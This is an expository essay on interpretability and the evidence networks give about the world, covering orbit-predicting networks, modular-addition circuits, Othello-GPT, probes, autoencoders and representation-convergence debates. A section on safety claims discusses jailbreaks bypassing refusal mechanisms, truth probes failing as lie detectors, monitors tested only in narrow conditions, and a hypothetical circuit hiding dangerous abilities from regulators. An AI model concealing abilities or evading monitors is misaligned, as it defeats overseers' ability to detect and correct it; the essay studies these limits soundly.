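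The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last term is the pull of the star. Liu and colleagues trained networks that could see different numbers of past positions, and used probes to check how well various quantities could be read from the activations:

| Past positions available | Score for force | Score for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
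| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network represented the force almost perfectly when given two positions, but when given 100, it represented the length, width and orientation of the ellipse instead, as if it fitted a curve to the whole path and then followed it. Liu and colleagues call the first a Newtonian world model and the second a Keplerian one.

The Newtonian result is less surprising than it sounds. Rearranging the equation shows that each component of the force is a weighted sum of three positions: the two that the network receives and the one it has to predict. Any network that predicts well from two positions therefore handles everything needed to read off those components, whether or not it calculates a force along the way. (This doesn't explain why the probe could also read the total strength of the force, which is not a weighted sum of positions.)

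The problem was also easier because every planet in these simulations orbits a star with the same mass, which a network can learn once. In the simulations by Vafa and colleagues, the star's mass ranged from half to five times the Sun's. A network would need at least three positions to find the star's pull there, so limiting it to two would have made the right law impossible to apply.

The Keplerian networks predicted better, especially far into the future. An ellipse fitted to 100 noisy positions averages out most of the noise, while a force calculated from two noisy positions does not. Someone who chose by accuracy alone would have chosen the networks that represented force less well.

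### Which structure a success is evidence for

A planet that orbits a star undisturbed follows the same ellipse each time. A network tracks structure in that motion if its activations match the ellipse's size, shape and orientation and its predictions rely on those activations. Liu and colleagues treat the Keplerian networks as curve-fitters that lack real scientific understanding, but failing to learn Newton's law is not evidence that a network has learned only surface patterns.

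Kepler's structure is also closer to Newton's than the contrast suggests. One quantity that Liu and colleagues found in the Keplerian networks is the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, an arrow that points from the star to the planet's closest approach. The arrow stays fixed because gravity weakens with exactly the square of the distance. If gravity weakened slightly faster, the ellipse would slowly turn, and the arrow with it. A network that relies on the arrow staying fixed therefore relies on a consequence of the inverse-square law, even if it never calculates a force.

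Neither experiment gave a network any reason to go further. Vafa and colleagues generated their orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at a given time, and they left out the pull of the planets on one another. The simulations by Liu and colleagues had one planet each. Every orbit in both datasets was therefore an ellipse, apart from tiny numerical errors, and a network that mastered ellipses could not have reduced its error by learning about forces. (Whether the original network had mastered them is unclear. Its poor map of space suggests that it had something messier.)

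"The right law" is too vague a standard for judging a predictive success. Success at a task is evidence for whatever all the ways of achieving it have in common. The Earth's position tomorrow can be predicted with a quadratic rule, Kepler's ellipses or Newton's law, which share little more than the fact that planets don't change course suddenly. Predicting whole orbits in unfamiliar solar systems rules out the quadratic rule, but not Kepler's ellipses or Newton's law. Both give elliptical orbits, so this success is evidence for the ellipses. Telling the two apart requires cases where their predictions differ, such as a planet that another planet pulls off course. Le Verrier used Newton's law to find Neptune from a disturbance of this kind, which Kepler's ellipses don't account for.

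The no-miracles argument also has to be stated for a particular structure, because how rarely inaccurate systems succeed depends on what they have to be accurate about. It is hard to see how a network could predict orbits years ahead while getting their shape wrong, but the Keplerian networks show that a network can easily predict them without accurately representing the force.

A serious weakness of this way of interpreting a success is that nobody can list all the ways of achieving it. Before Vafa and colleagues' work, few people would have guessed that a network could choose legal Othello moves by grouping together boards that have the same legal moves. A theorem avoids this problem because its proof covers every system that meets its conditions, including systems nobody has thought of. But those conditions are much stricter than anything researchers have shown for AlphaFold2 or a weather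 model. Researchers can move towards them by adding changes to the environment one at a time, with each success ruling out some of the remaining ways of getting the answer right.

Even a long series of such successes would not rule out every law that is slightly wrong. Newton's law of gravity passed nearly every test for two centuries. But Mercury's elliptical orbit rotates about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more per century than the law predicts, and astronomers had no good explanation until Einstein replaced the law in 1915.

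## Whether structure found inside a network is really there

Researchers have to look inside a network to learn which structure it relies on. They may miss structure the network uses if they look for the wrong thing, and a method that is too flexible may lead them to find structure they introduced themselves.

### Addition as rotation

The clearest success so far is in simple arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 30 gives 17. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, so by then it was doing more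 than recalling answers.

Nanda and colleagues worked out its method from the weights and activations. The network places the numbers from 0 to 112 around a circle, which turns addition into rotation, much as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. It uses five circles at once. On each of them, counting up by one means turning by $k/113$ of a full circle, where $k$ is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. On the first circle, 100 + 30 works like this:

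1. Each step is 14/113 of a turn, or about 44.6°. After removing complete turns, 100 is at 140.2° and 30 is at 258.1°. The network stores each angle as its cosine and sine.
2. It combines these with a rule from school trigonometry, $\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$. Here that gives $(-0.768)(-0.207) - (0.640)(-0.978) = 0.786$. A similar rule gives the sine, and together they fix the angle of the sum at 38.2°.
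3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The number 17 is at 38.2°, so it scores 1, the maximum.

One circle isn't enough, because 25 is only about 3° away from 17 on it and scores 0.998. On the other four circles, 25 scores −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418. The network adds up the scores from all five circles:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}$$

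If the circles count equally, 17 gets 5 and 25 gets about 1.4.

With suitable weights for the five circles, this formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the main layer with simple combinations of waves, and the loss rose by only 3%. When they removed the ten directions in activation space that carry the cosines and sines of the sum, the network did worse than random guessing. When they deleted everything from its output except the terms for the five circles, the loss fell by 70%, so the part their account leaves out was slightly hurting performance.

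This network tracks structure by any reasonable standard. The numbers it adds form a cycle, its internal points form matching cycles, and its answers depend on those internal cycles. Nanda and colleagues had an advantage, though, because addition was already well understood.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a slightly different network seems to use the circles in another way. They trained two transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which controls how information moves between positions in the input, and the other had attention fixed at a constant. They concluded that the ordinary network adds angles, which they call the clock algorithm, while the one with fixed attention averages the two points.

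An ordinary clock face shows why averaging works. The point halfway between 10 and 3 lies inside the face, in the direction midway between 12 and 1. That direction is 15° from the top, and doubling it gives 30°, which is 1 o'clock, the right answer for 10 + 3. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints along the same line through the centre, so each answer gets a pair of opposite slices, as in a pizza. The method fails for numbers that face each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network's score for each answer reflects this weakness:

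$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $w$ is the angle of one step. The first factor shrinks to zero as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides.

Using several circles compensates for the sums that a single circle gets wrong. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the pizza network, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three, it got 91.4% right, while the clock network got every sum right. On single circles, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, but the clock formula, which describes the wrong algorithm, still accounted for 75%. This supports Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement that an explanation predict a network's activations as well as its outputs.

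Later work has disputed the contrast. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling step by running every possible input through the layer, without explaining how the layer does it. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. On their account, each unit responds only if the answer belongs to a certain group of numbers, and the groups for different circles overlap at the right answer. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The network's groups are fuzzier because a prime modulus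 such as 59 or 113 can't be split into smaller factors as 91 can.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), a group that included most of the same researchers, downloaded the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they report that the numbers entering its units, just before the nonlinear step, formed the same filled disc as in the pizza network, with two directions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. Hundreds of newly trained networks of both designs gave nearly identical results. The researchers conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

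If they are right, most of what Nanda and colleagues found still holds. The numbers lie on circles, and the output consists of waves in $a+b-c$. The second step is in doubt because the strongest tests by Nanda and colleagues checked that the layer produces the cosine and sine of the sum, which a network could get by either route. Whether clock and pizza count as one algorithm also depends on how much detail is included. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that search a network of roads in the same order but store their lists differently.

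Researchers can also miss structure by describing a network in the wrong terms. Networks that learn modular multiplication looked much messier than those that learn addition, apparently using every frequency instead of a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to researchers describing the networks with waves suited to addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with $3^2 = 2$, $3^3 = 6$ and $3^5 = 5$. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, to get $3^5$, which is 5. The exponents repeat in a cycle, so they can be placed on a circle. When described with waves that vary with the exponent instead of the number itself, the network's internal values use only a few frequencies, and its method is again addition on a circle.

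### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a harder case, because what it needs to track changes with every move. Yetman (2025) uses it in *Representation in large language models* to argue that language models don't just look up memorised answers. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained this transformer on millions of lists of moves such as A4, E6, B3, without giving it the rules or any information that there was a board. At its best, 99.99% of the moves it predicted were legal. They then trained a version on data that left out a quarter of all possible games, so it couldn't have memorised those games. In ordinary play, 99.98% of its moves were legal.

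Li and colleagues trained probes to read from Othello-GPT's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which take weighted sums of activations, failed, but more complex ones worked. Neel Nanda and colleagues then tried the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", and linear probes succeeded. These labels suit the task better because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides, and the legal moves depend on which pieces belong to the player about to move.

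Nanda and colleagues also edited the model's internal board. At each layer, they added a vector to the activations that was meant to switch one tile between "yours" and "mine". Othello-GPT's predicted moves then changed to fit the edited board, even though its input was the same list of moves. This is good evidence that the model uses its internal board to predict moves. Late in a game, however, it often computes a move before it has finished computing the board, probably because nearly every empty square is legal by then.

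An Othello player updates the board with one rule. A new tile captures any unbroken line of opposing tiles between it and another tile of the same colour. In 2024 a group including Adam Karvonen and Can Rager reported evidence that Othello-GPT instead uses many local rules, each covering a few squares. One rule might cover only a move to A4 that captures the tiles on B4 and C4. This is plausible because nothing in a transformer's design makes what it learns about one edge of the board apply to another, even though the game's rule is the same everywhere.

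A world model should include both the states of a domain and how they change. Othello-GPT seems to represent the states, but its model of the changes is a patchwork. This may also be why such networks can look different under different tests. Vafa and colleagues found that when their network learned new tasks from few examples, it relied on which moves were legal rather than on the full board. A network can use its representation of the board to choose the next move without using it for other tasks.

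### What probes can find in random labels

A probe is a trained model, so it may learn the answers instead of finding them in the network. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses the language model BERT, where a linear probe can read a word's part of speech from the activations with more than 97% accuracy. This accuracy alone doesn't show that BERT represents nouns and verbs. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a check called a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 12, and trained a probe to read these labels from the activations. No language model could have learned the labels, because they didn't exist when it was trained, but a probe can still do well by memorising which label goes with which word.

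The gap between a probe's scores on parts of speech and on random labels is more informative than either score alone. If a probe scored 97% on parts of speech and 95% on random labels, its success would be very weak evidence that the language model represents parts of speech. The evidence would be much stronger if the probe scored only 60% on random labels. Hewitt and Liang found that some commonly used probes did well on both tasks.

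Small linear probes reduce the problem because they have less capacity to memorise. Yetman argues that if a simple probe can read a property, the rest of a large network could use it, just as an adult can follow scavenger-hunt clues that a child can follow. But the network may not use it. Yanai Elazar and colleagues reported in 2021 that how easily a probe reads a property does not correlate with how much a language model's performance drops when researchers remove that property.

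### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

Interventions avoid some of these problems because they test what a network uses. Researchers call an algorithm a causal abstraction of a network if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding changes to the network's activations. They usually test this with interchange interventions, in which they copy activations from the network's run on one input into its run on another. They also need a map from the algorithm's variables to the network's activations.

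Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs the task, if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated. The theorem also requires the possible inputs to be countable, as texts are. No two inputs may produce the same activations at any layer, and for each layer, some setting of its activations must be able to produce each output. The layers must also have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

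The conditions suggest why the result holds. If every input produces different activations, the activations identify the input, and an unlimited map can compute from them the value each of the algorithm's variables should have. After an intervention, the map can set the activations to whatever values make the network give the output the algorithm requires. The map is therefore running the algorithm, so the network only has to be able to produce each output. Millière raised this problem, which closely resembles Newman's objection.

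Sutter and colleagues trained such maps to test whether they could be found in practice, which an existence proof doesn't show. In one task, a network receives two pairs of items and must output whether both pairs match or neither does. They measured how often the network's output after an intervention matched the algorithm's prediction, which would happen about half the time by chance. With a flexible nonlinear map, networks with random weights scored over 80%.

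Their other task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two larger models they tested learned the task, yet nonlinear maps perfectly matched an algorithm for the task to untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task around step 3,000 of training, but one of the more complex maps scored nearly 100% for that model from the start.

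Linear maps gave more sensible results. They came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with its ability. But researchers have found that networks store some information nonlinearly, which a strictly linear method would miss. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and Sutter and colleagues offer no principled way to choose how complex a map should be. In practice, even nonlinear maps did not fit every algorithm. One of the algorithms for the four-item task never scored much above 50%, apparently because the map was too small.

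A simple safeguard is to try the same method on an untrained network. If the method finds the same algorithm there, finding it in the trained network is not evidence that the network learned it.

### Features from random weights

Researchers don't always have an algorithm in mind. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find a network's features without being told what they are. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, probably because networks represent more properties than they have units by giving each property its own direction in activation space. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few of them. Its training minimises

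$$\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j |z_j|$$

where $a$ is the original activations, $\hat a$ is the reconstruction, $z_j$ is how strongly feature $j$ is active, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using many features.

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed the feature at ten times its original value, Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and even claimed to be the bridge. When they turned up a feature for brain sciences, Claude named neuroscience instead of physics as the most interesting science.

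Autoencoders find plausible features even in untrained networks. Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that features from transformers with random weights scored about as well on an automated test of interpretability as features from trained ones. In this test, a language model reads passages that activate a feature and describes the feature. The score measures how well the description predicts which other passages activate it.

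A random network still passes on information about the words it receives, so an autoencoder can find directions that respond to certain words, and a language model can describe them accurately. These features are real patterns in Dennett's sense, but the patterns come from the text. Testing whether a feature can be described accurately therefore can't distinguish these patterns from ones the network learned. Templeton and colleagues have better evidence, because changing the features they found changed what Claude wrote.

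### What makes a feature real

Prediction is too weak a test, since features from random weights can pass it. Causal effects are better evidence, but turning up the bridge feature shows only that it can control what Claude writes, not that Claude relies on it when discussing the bridge normally. A value ten times higher may put the network in a state that it never reaches by itself. Joshi and colleagues add that a direction that steers a model towards honesty, for example, may mix honesty with other things. Deleting a feature is closer to the right test, but a lack of effect proves little if the network has a backup that can take over.

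Requiring a feature to be unique is probably too strict. Maxime Méloux and colleagues listed every candidate explanation of certain kinds for small networks that compute logical functions. In 2025 they reported that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could pass the causal tests. Similarly, a feature in one autoencoder's dictionary may split into several narrower ones in another's, depending on the settings.

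Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think such results are a problem only for people who expect a network to have one true set of parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real mechanism. Williams and colleagues suggest judging a division of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. They are right that a network can have several good descriptions, but their standard needs a limit on how complicated a description may be, because Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps that let them intervene successfully on untrained models.

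When several descriptions of a network are equally good, Joshi and colleagues propose claiming only what they all share. Suppose one autoencoder has separate features for speech and music, while another fits the same activations equally well with features that blend the two. Then we can't justifiably say that the network has a feature for speech. Recordings in which the speech changes while the music stays the same might settle the matter. Joshi and colleagues note that their approach is close to structural realism, because what the descriptions share is a set of relations. For example, rotating one of the circles for modular addition, or choosing different axes for it, leaves the numbers in the same order around it.

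The most relevant test of whether a network tracks structure is whether the network itself uses the feature. Yetman's conditions for a representation, like Harding's, require that an internal state carries information about something and that the network uses that information. Yetman adds that using the information must enable robust behaviour related to that thing. A map of Toronto meets the conditions for someone navigating by it, but not for someone using it to soak up spilled milk. The map also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink to a traveller, whose behaviour has nothing to do with ink.

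These conditions exclude features from untrained networks, since an untrained network does nothing well that its features could help explain. They help less in choosing between algorithms for a trained network, where the theorem by Sutter and colleagues applies in full. For that, researchers still need Millière's two restrictions, that the maps be simple and that they be tested on new inputs and interventions. The circles for modular addition meet all these requirements, and the tile states in Othello-GPT meet most of them. Few of the millions of features that autoencoders have extracted from large language models have been tested comparably.

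### Safety claims based on internal structure

AI developers hope to use such methods to detect dangerous behaviour that doesn't show in a model's answers. Joshi and colleagues consider claims about refusal, a chatbot's tendency to turn down harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from the activations, the activations contain information about refusal, but the chatbot may not use it. If changing the activations changes how often the chatbot refuses, they affect refusal on the tested prompts. Other mechanisms may also affect refusal, and a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards) might work through one of them. Claiming that a certain change would have prevented one particular harmful answer would require still stronger evidence.

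Published claims often blur these differences. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. The count depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely.

Research on lie detection shows the practical risk of misidentifying what a probe has found. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes that were supposed to read from a model's activations whether a statement was true. The probes were right between 72% and 97% of the time on six sets of statements, but their accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance, on versions of the same statements with a "not" in them. The probes had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in simple sentences. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later built better datasets and used interventions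 to check that the directions they found affected a model's outputs.

Even a perfect truth probe would not be a lie detector. Williams and colleagues point out that fiction, jokes and role play contain false statements that are not lies, and that someone can deceive without saying anything false. On the usual definitions, lying requires a belief and deception requires an intention, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions. Concealment is also not always bad. A circuit that hides dangerous abilities from regulators and one that withholds people's home addresses both suppress information, but a developer should remove only the first.

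One response is to set aside the question of what is really inside a network. Neel Nanda and others argued in 2025 that researchers should judge their methods by success on measurable tasks that stand in for the real goal. This makes sense for a monitor that only has to raise an alarm, as long as it is used in conditions like those in which it was tested. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations under which the method would succeed at the task but fail at the real goal. For safety, the worrying conditions are usually untested, so it matters why the monitor works.

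Failing to find a dangerous feature is even weaker evidence that it is absent. Someone who had tried only linear probes for black and white tiles would have wrongly reported that Othello-GPT has no internal representation of the board.

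## Whether agreement between networks is evidence about the world

Comparing networks is a way to find structure without knowing in advance what to look for. If networks with different designs and training data arrange the same items in the same way, an obvious possible explanation is that they all reflect structure in the world the data came from.

Scientists treat agreement between independent measurements as evidence. In the early twentieth century the physicist Jean Perrin collected more than a dozen estimates of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. They came from the jiggling of tiny particles in water, the blue of the sky, radioactive decay and other phenomena, and they roughly agreed. This helped convince doubters that molecules exist, because the methods had so little in common that they were unlikely to share a mistake.

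Suppose five networks all contain a certain pattern. Each had a 90% chance of containing it if the world does, and a 30% chance of containing it through some quirk of training if the world doesn't. One network multiplies the odds that the pattern is in the world by 0.9/0.3 = 3. If the quirks are independent, five networks multiply the odds by $3^5 = 243$, which raises a probability of 10% to 96%. But if the quirk comes from data that all five share, so that either all five contain the pattern or none do, they count as one network and the probability rises only to 25%.

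### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. On this view, pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and networks trained on either would gradually recover the structure of that world. Huh and colleagues connect their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view of science that Laudan attacked.

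Huh and colleagues propose three causes of agreement between networks. The more tasks a network has to do, the fewer ways there are of doing them all. Larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best solution, if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions, and they think it does so more strongly in larger networks. This last cause weakens the case for treating agreement as evidence, because a bias towards simplicity that all networks share would make them agree even about a subject that isn't simple.

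Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world, which consists of separate events. Each event has exactly one picture and one description, and neither leaves anything out. They consider networks that learn which observations tend to occur close together in time. With enough data, the similarity that such a network assigns to observations $a$ and $b$ becomes

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant}$$

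where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that they occur together. If thunder and lightning each occur in 1% of moments, chance alone would put them together in 0.01%. If they actually occur together in 0.5%, the logarithm is $\log 50 \approx 3.9$. Pictures and descriptions of the same events have the same probabilities, so both networks learn the same similarities.

Real pictures and descriptions leave things out, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. Words can't fully convey a solar eclipse, and it is hard to photograph "I believe in the freedom of speech". Even in the ideal case, the networks would converge only on which things occur together. A falling barometer and a storm occur together, but the barometer doesn't cause the storm, so even perfect agreement would not show that the networks had found causes or laws.

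### Neighbour overlap

To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues give both the same items, such as a picture for one and its caption for the other. They find each item's $k$ nearest neighbours in each network's activation space and calculate the average share of neighbours that the networks have in common:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of items, and $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the neighbours of item $i$ in the two networks. In a made-up example with five items and two neighbours each, the items lie along a line instead of in hundreds of dimensions:

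| Item | Position in image network | Nearest two | Position in language network | Nearest two | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 0 | eagle, aeroplane | 0 | eagle, aeroplane | 2 |
| Eagle | 1 | sparrow, aeroplane | 1 | sparrow, aeroplane | 2 |
| Aeroplane | 3 | eagle, sparrow | 5 | bus, bicycle | 0 |
| Bus | 7 | bicycle, aeroplane | 7 | bicycle, aeroplane | 2 |
| Bicycle | 8 | bus, aeroplane | 8 | bus, aeroplane | 2 |

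The image network puts the aeroplane near the birds, and the language network puts it near the other vehicles. The two networks share eight neighbours out of ten, an overlap of 0.8. Two unrelated networks would score 0.5 on average with so few items, so 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds.

Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours and 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, which gives a chance score of about 0.01. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more alike.

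### Calibrating the scores

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses the similarity of every pair of items, including pairs that are far apart. It also runs from 0 to 1, and the five-item example scores 0.94. Huh and colleagues saw only a very weak trend with CKA. They preferred neighbour overlap partly because the exact distance between very different items, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

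Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One reason is that larger networks are wider, and with many dimensions and few items, even unrelated networks get a high centered kernel alignment (CKA) score. The other reason is that larger networks have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which for networks with 24 and 32 layers is the highest of 768 scores. The more scores there are, the higher the maximum tends to be by chance.

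Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures. They search all the layers again for the best match, repeat this with many different shuffles, and find a threshold $c$ that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s-c}{1-c}\right)$$

where $s$ is the original score. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with how capable the language model was, and afterwards the correlation was 0.45. For neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. The distances between close neighbours did not agree after calibration. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's student, which says that networks converge only on which items are near which.

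### Neighbours, trees and distances

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argued in *Back into Plato's Cave* (April 2026) that neighbour overlap on 1,024 pictures detects only coarse similarities. If a small collection contains two cars, both networks will match them with each other. In a larger collection, a vision model may choose a car in the same pose, while a language model chooses a caption about the same model of car. When each item's ten nearest neighbours were compared, the overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 for 1,024 pictures to 0.008 for 15 million. That is still far above chance, but networks with identical arrangements would score 1 for any number of pictures. They conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

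*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) examines the contrast between neighbour overlap and CKA. The two scores differ in two ways at once, since neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global score that ignores exact distances. This score uses each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counts the links that both trees contain. In the five-item example, both trees link sparrow to eagle, eagle to aeroplane, aeroplane to bus, and bus to bicycle, so the trees match perfectly even though the aeroplane's neighbours don't.

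On the same 204 pairs of models, tree overlap also tended to rise with model size after calibration, and it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap. You and colleagues then required distances to agree, by giving each shared neighbour or link a weight of

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_A - \log d_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the distances in the two networks, adjusted for overall scale, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. The sparrow and the aeroplane are 3 apart in one network and 5 in the other, so their weight is 0.6 when $\tau = 1$ and 0.006 when $\tau = 0.1$. For the real models, about 85% of the agreement remained at $\tau = 1$, between 35% and 39% at 0.1, and about 6% at 0.01. The last figure sounds dramatic, but at that setting a mismatch of just 1% removes nearly two thirds of the weight. It is more telling that larger models' advantage also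 shrank as the test became stricter.

### The Lattice Representation Hypothesis

In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied to all of these groups in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They arrange the tests by strength in a mathematical ordering called a lattice. Two networks that agree on every distance must agree on which distances are longer, and therefore on neighbours and trees. But networks can share a tree without sharing neighbours, as in the five-item example, or the reverse. The Lattice Representation Hypothesis is that studies disagree because they apply tests from different places in this ordering. Its second claim is that how researchers train networks, and what they train them to do, determines which tests the networks reliably pass.

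Shi and colleagues found that comparing minimum spanning trees adds little to comparing nearest neighbours. Every minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links shared by the trees of vision and language models. Tree overlap is therefore weak evidence that the models agree on global structure.

Their main objection to Gröger and colleagues is that calibration can itself remove a real trend. The threshold tends to follow the layers with the highest chance level, which need not be the ones that match best. Suppose a small pair of networks scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a larger pair scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 because one of its layers has many effective dimensions. After calibration the small pair scores 0.22 and the larger pair 0.14, so the order reverses. Shi and colleagues measured how closely CKA followed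 the size of the language model in four families, where 1 means that it always rises with size and −1 that it always falls:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layers in advance instead of searching for the best match, the calibrated trend kept its direction in every family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. That seems right, though two of the families had only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend. Gröger and colleagues' calibration method is good for checking whether a match could be due to chance, but poor for comparing how closely different pairs match.

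They also found that even the trend that had survived calibration can depend on a minor technical choice, which is a problem for everyone in this exchange. Huh and colleagues trim the largest activations before they compare networks. Without that step, the trends for BLOOMZ's middle layers reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

Shi and colleagues' reply to Koepke and colleagues is less of a rebuttal, because both groups explain the falling overlap in much the same way. Ten neighbours cover a shorter distance in a denser collection, so the test measures agreement on finer detail. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the collection grew from 256 pictures to 16,384. The overlap hardly changed between copies of one language model trained from different random starting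 weights, so networks can agree on fine detail even though vision and language models mostly don't.

Networks can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the world. Shi and colleagues trained many copies of a simple network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Such a network can stretch its internal representation in one direction without affecting the output. Under plain training, none of 48 pairs passed the tests of neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite sample size. When a penalty on large weights prevented this stretching, the copies agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upwards. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) similarly describes a network simple enough to solve exactly, in which perfect agreement is possible but most of the best solutions don't have it. In such cases, agreement depends on the networks' inductive bias.

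### Natural abstractions

Convergence also matters to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, that the structure of the world leads many different kinds of mind to the same concepts. If he is right, AI systems and people should share many concepts, which should make it easier to find out what a system is thinking about or to specify a goal using concepts it already has.

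Wentworth and David Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) makes part of this precise. A latent variable is something that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Take two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$.
- **Redundancy.** $X_1$ alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, and so is $X_2$ alone.

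Suppose someone flips a biased coin 2,000 times and divides the results into two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates between the batches because they are related only through it. It is also approximately redundant, because either batch alone is enough to estimate it to within about three percentage points. If each batch had only one flip, the bias would still mediate between them, but neither would be enough to estimate it accurately.

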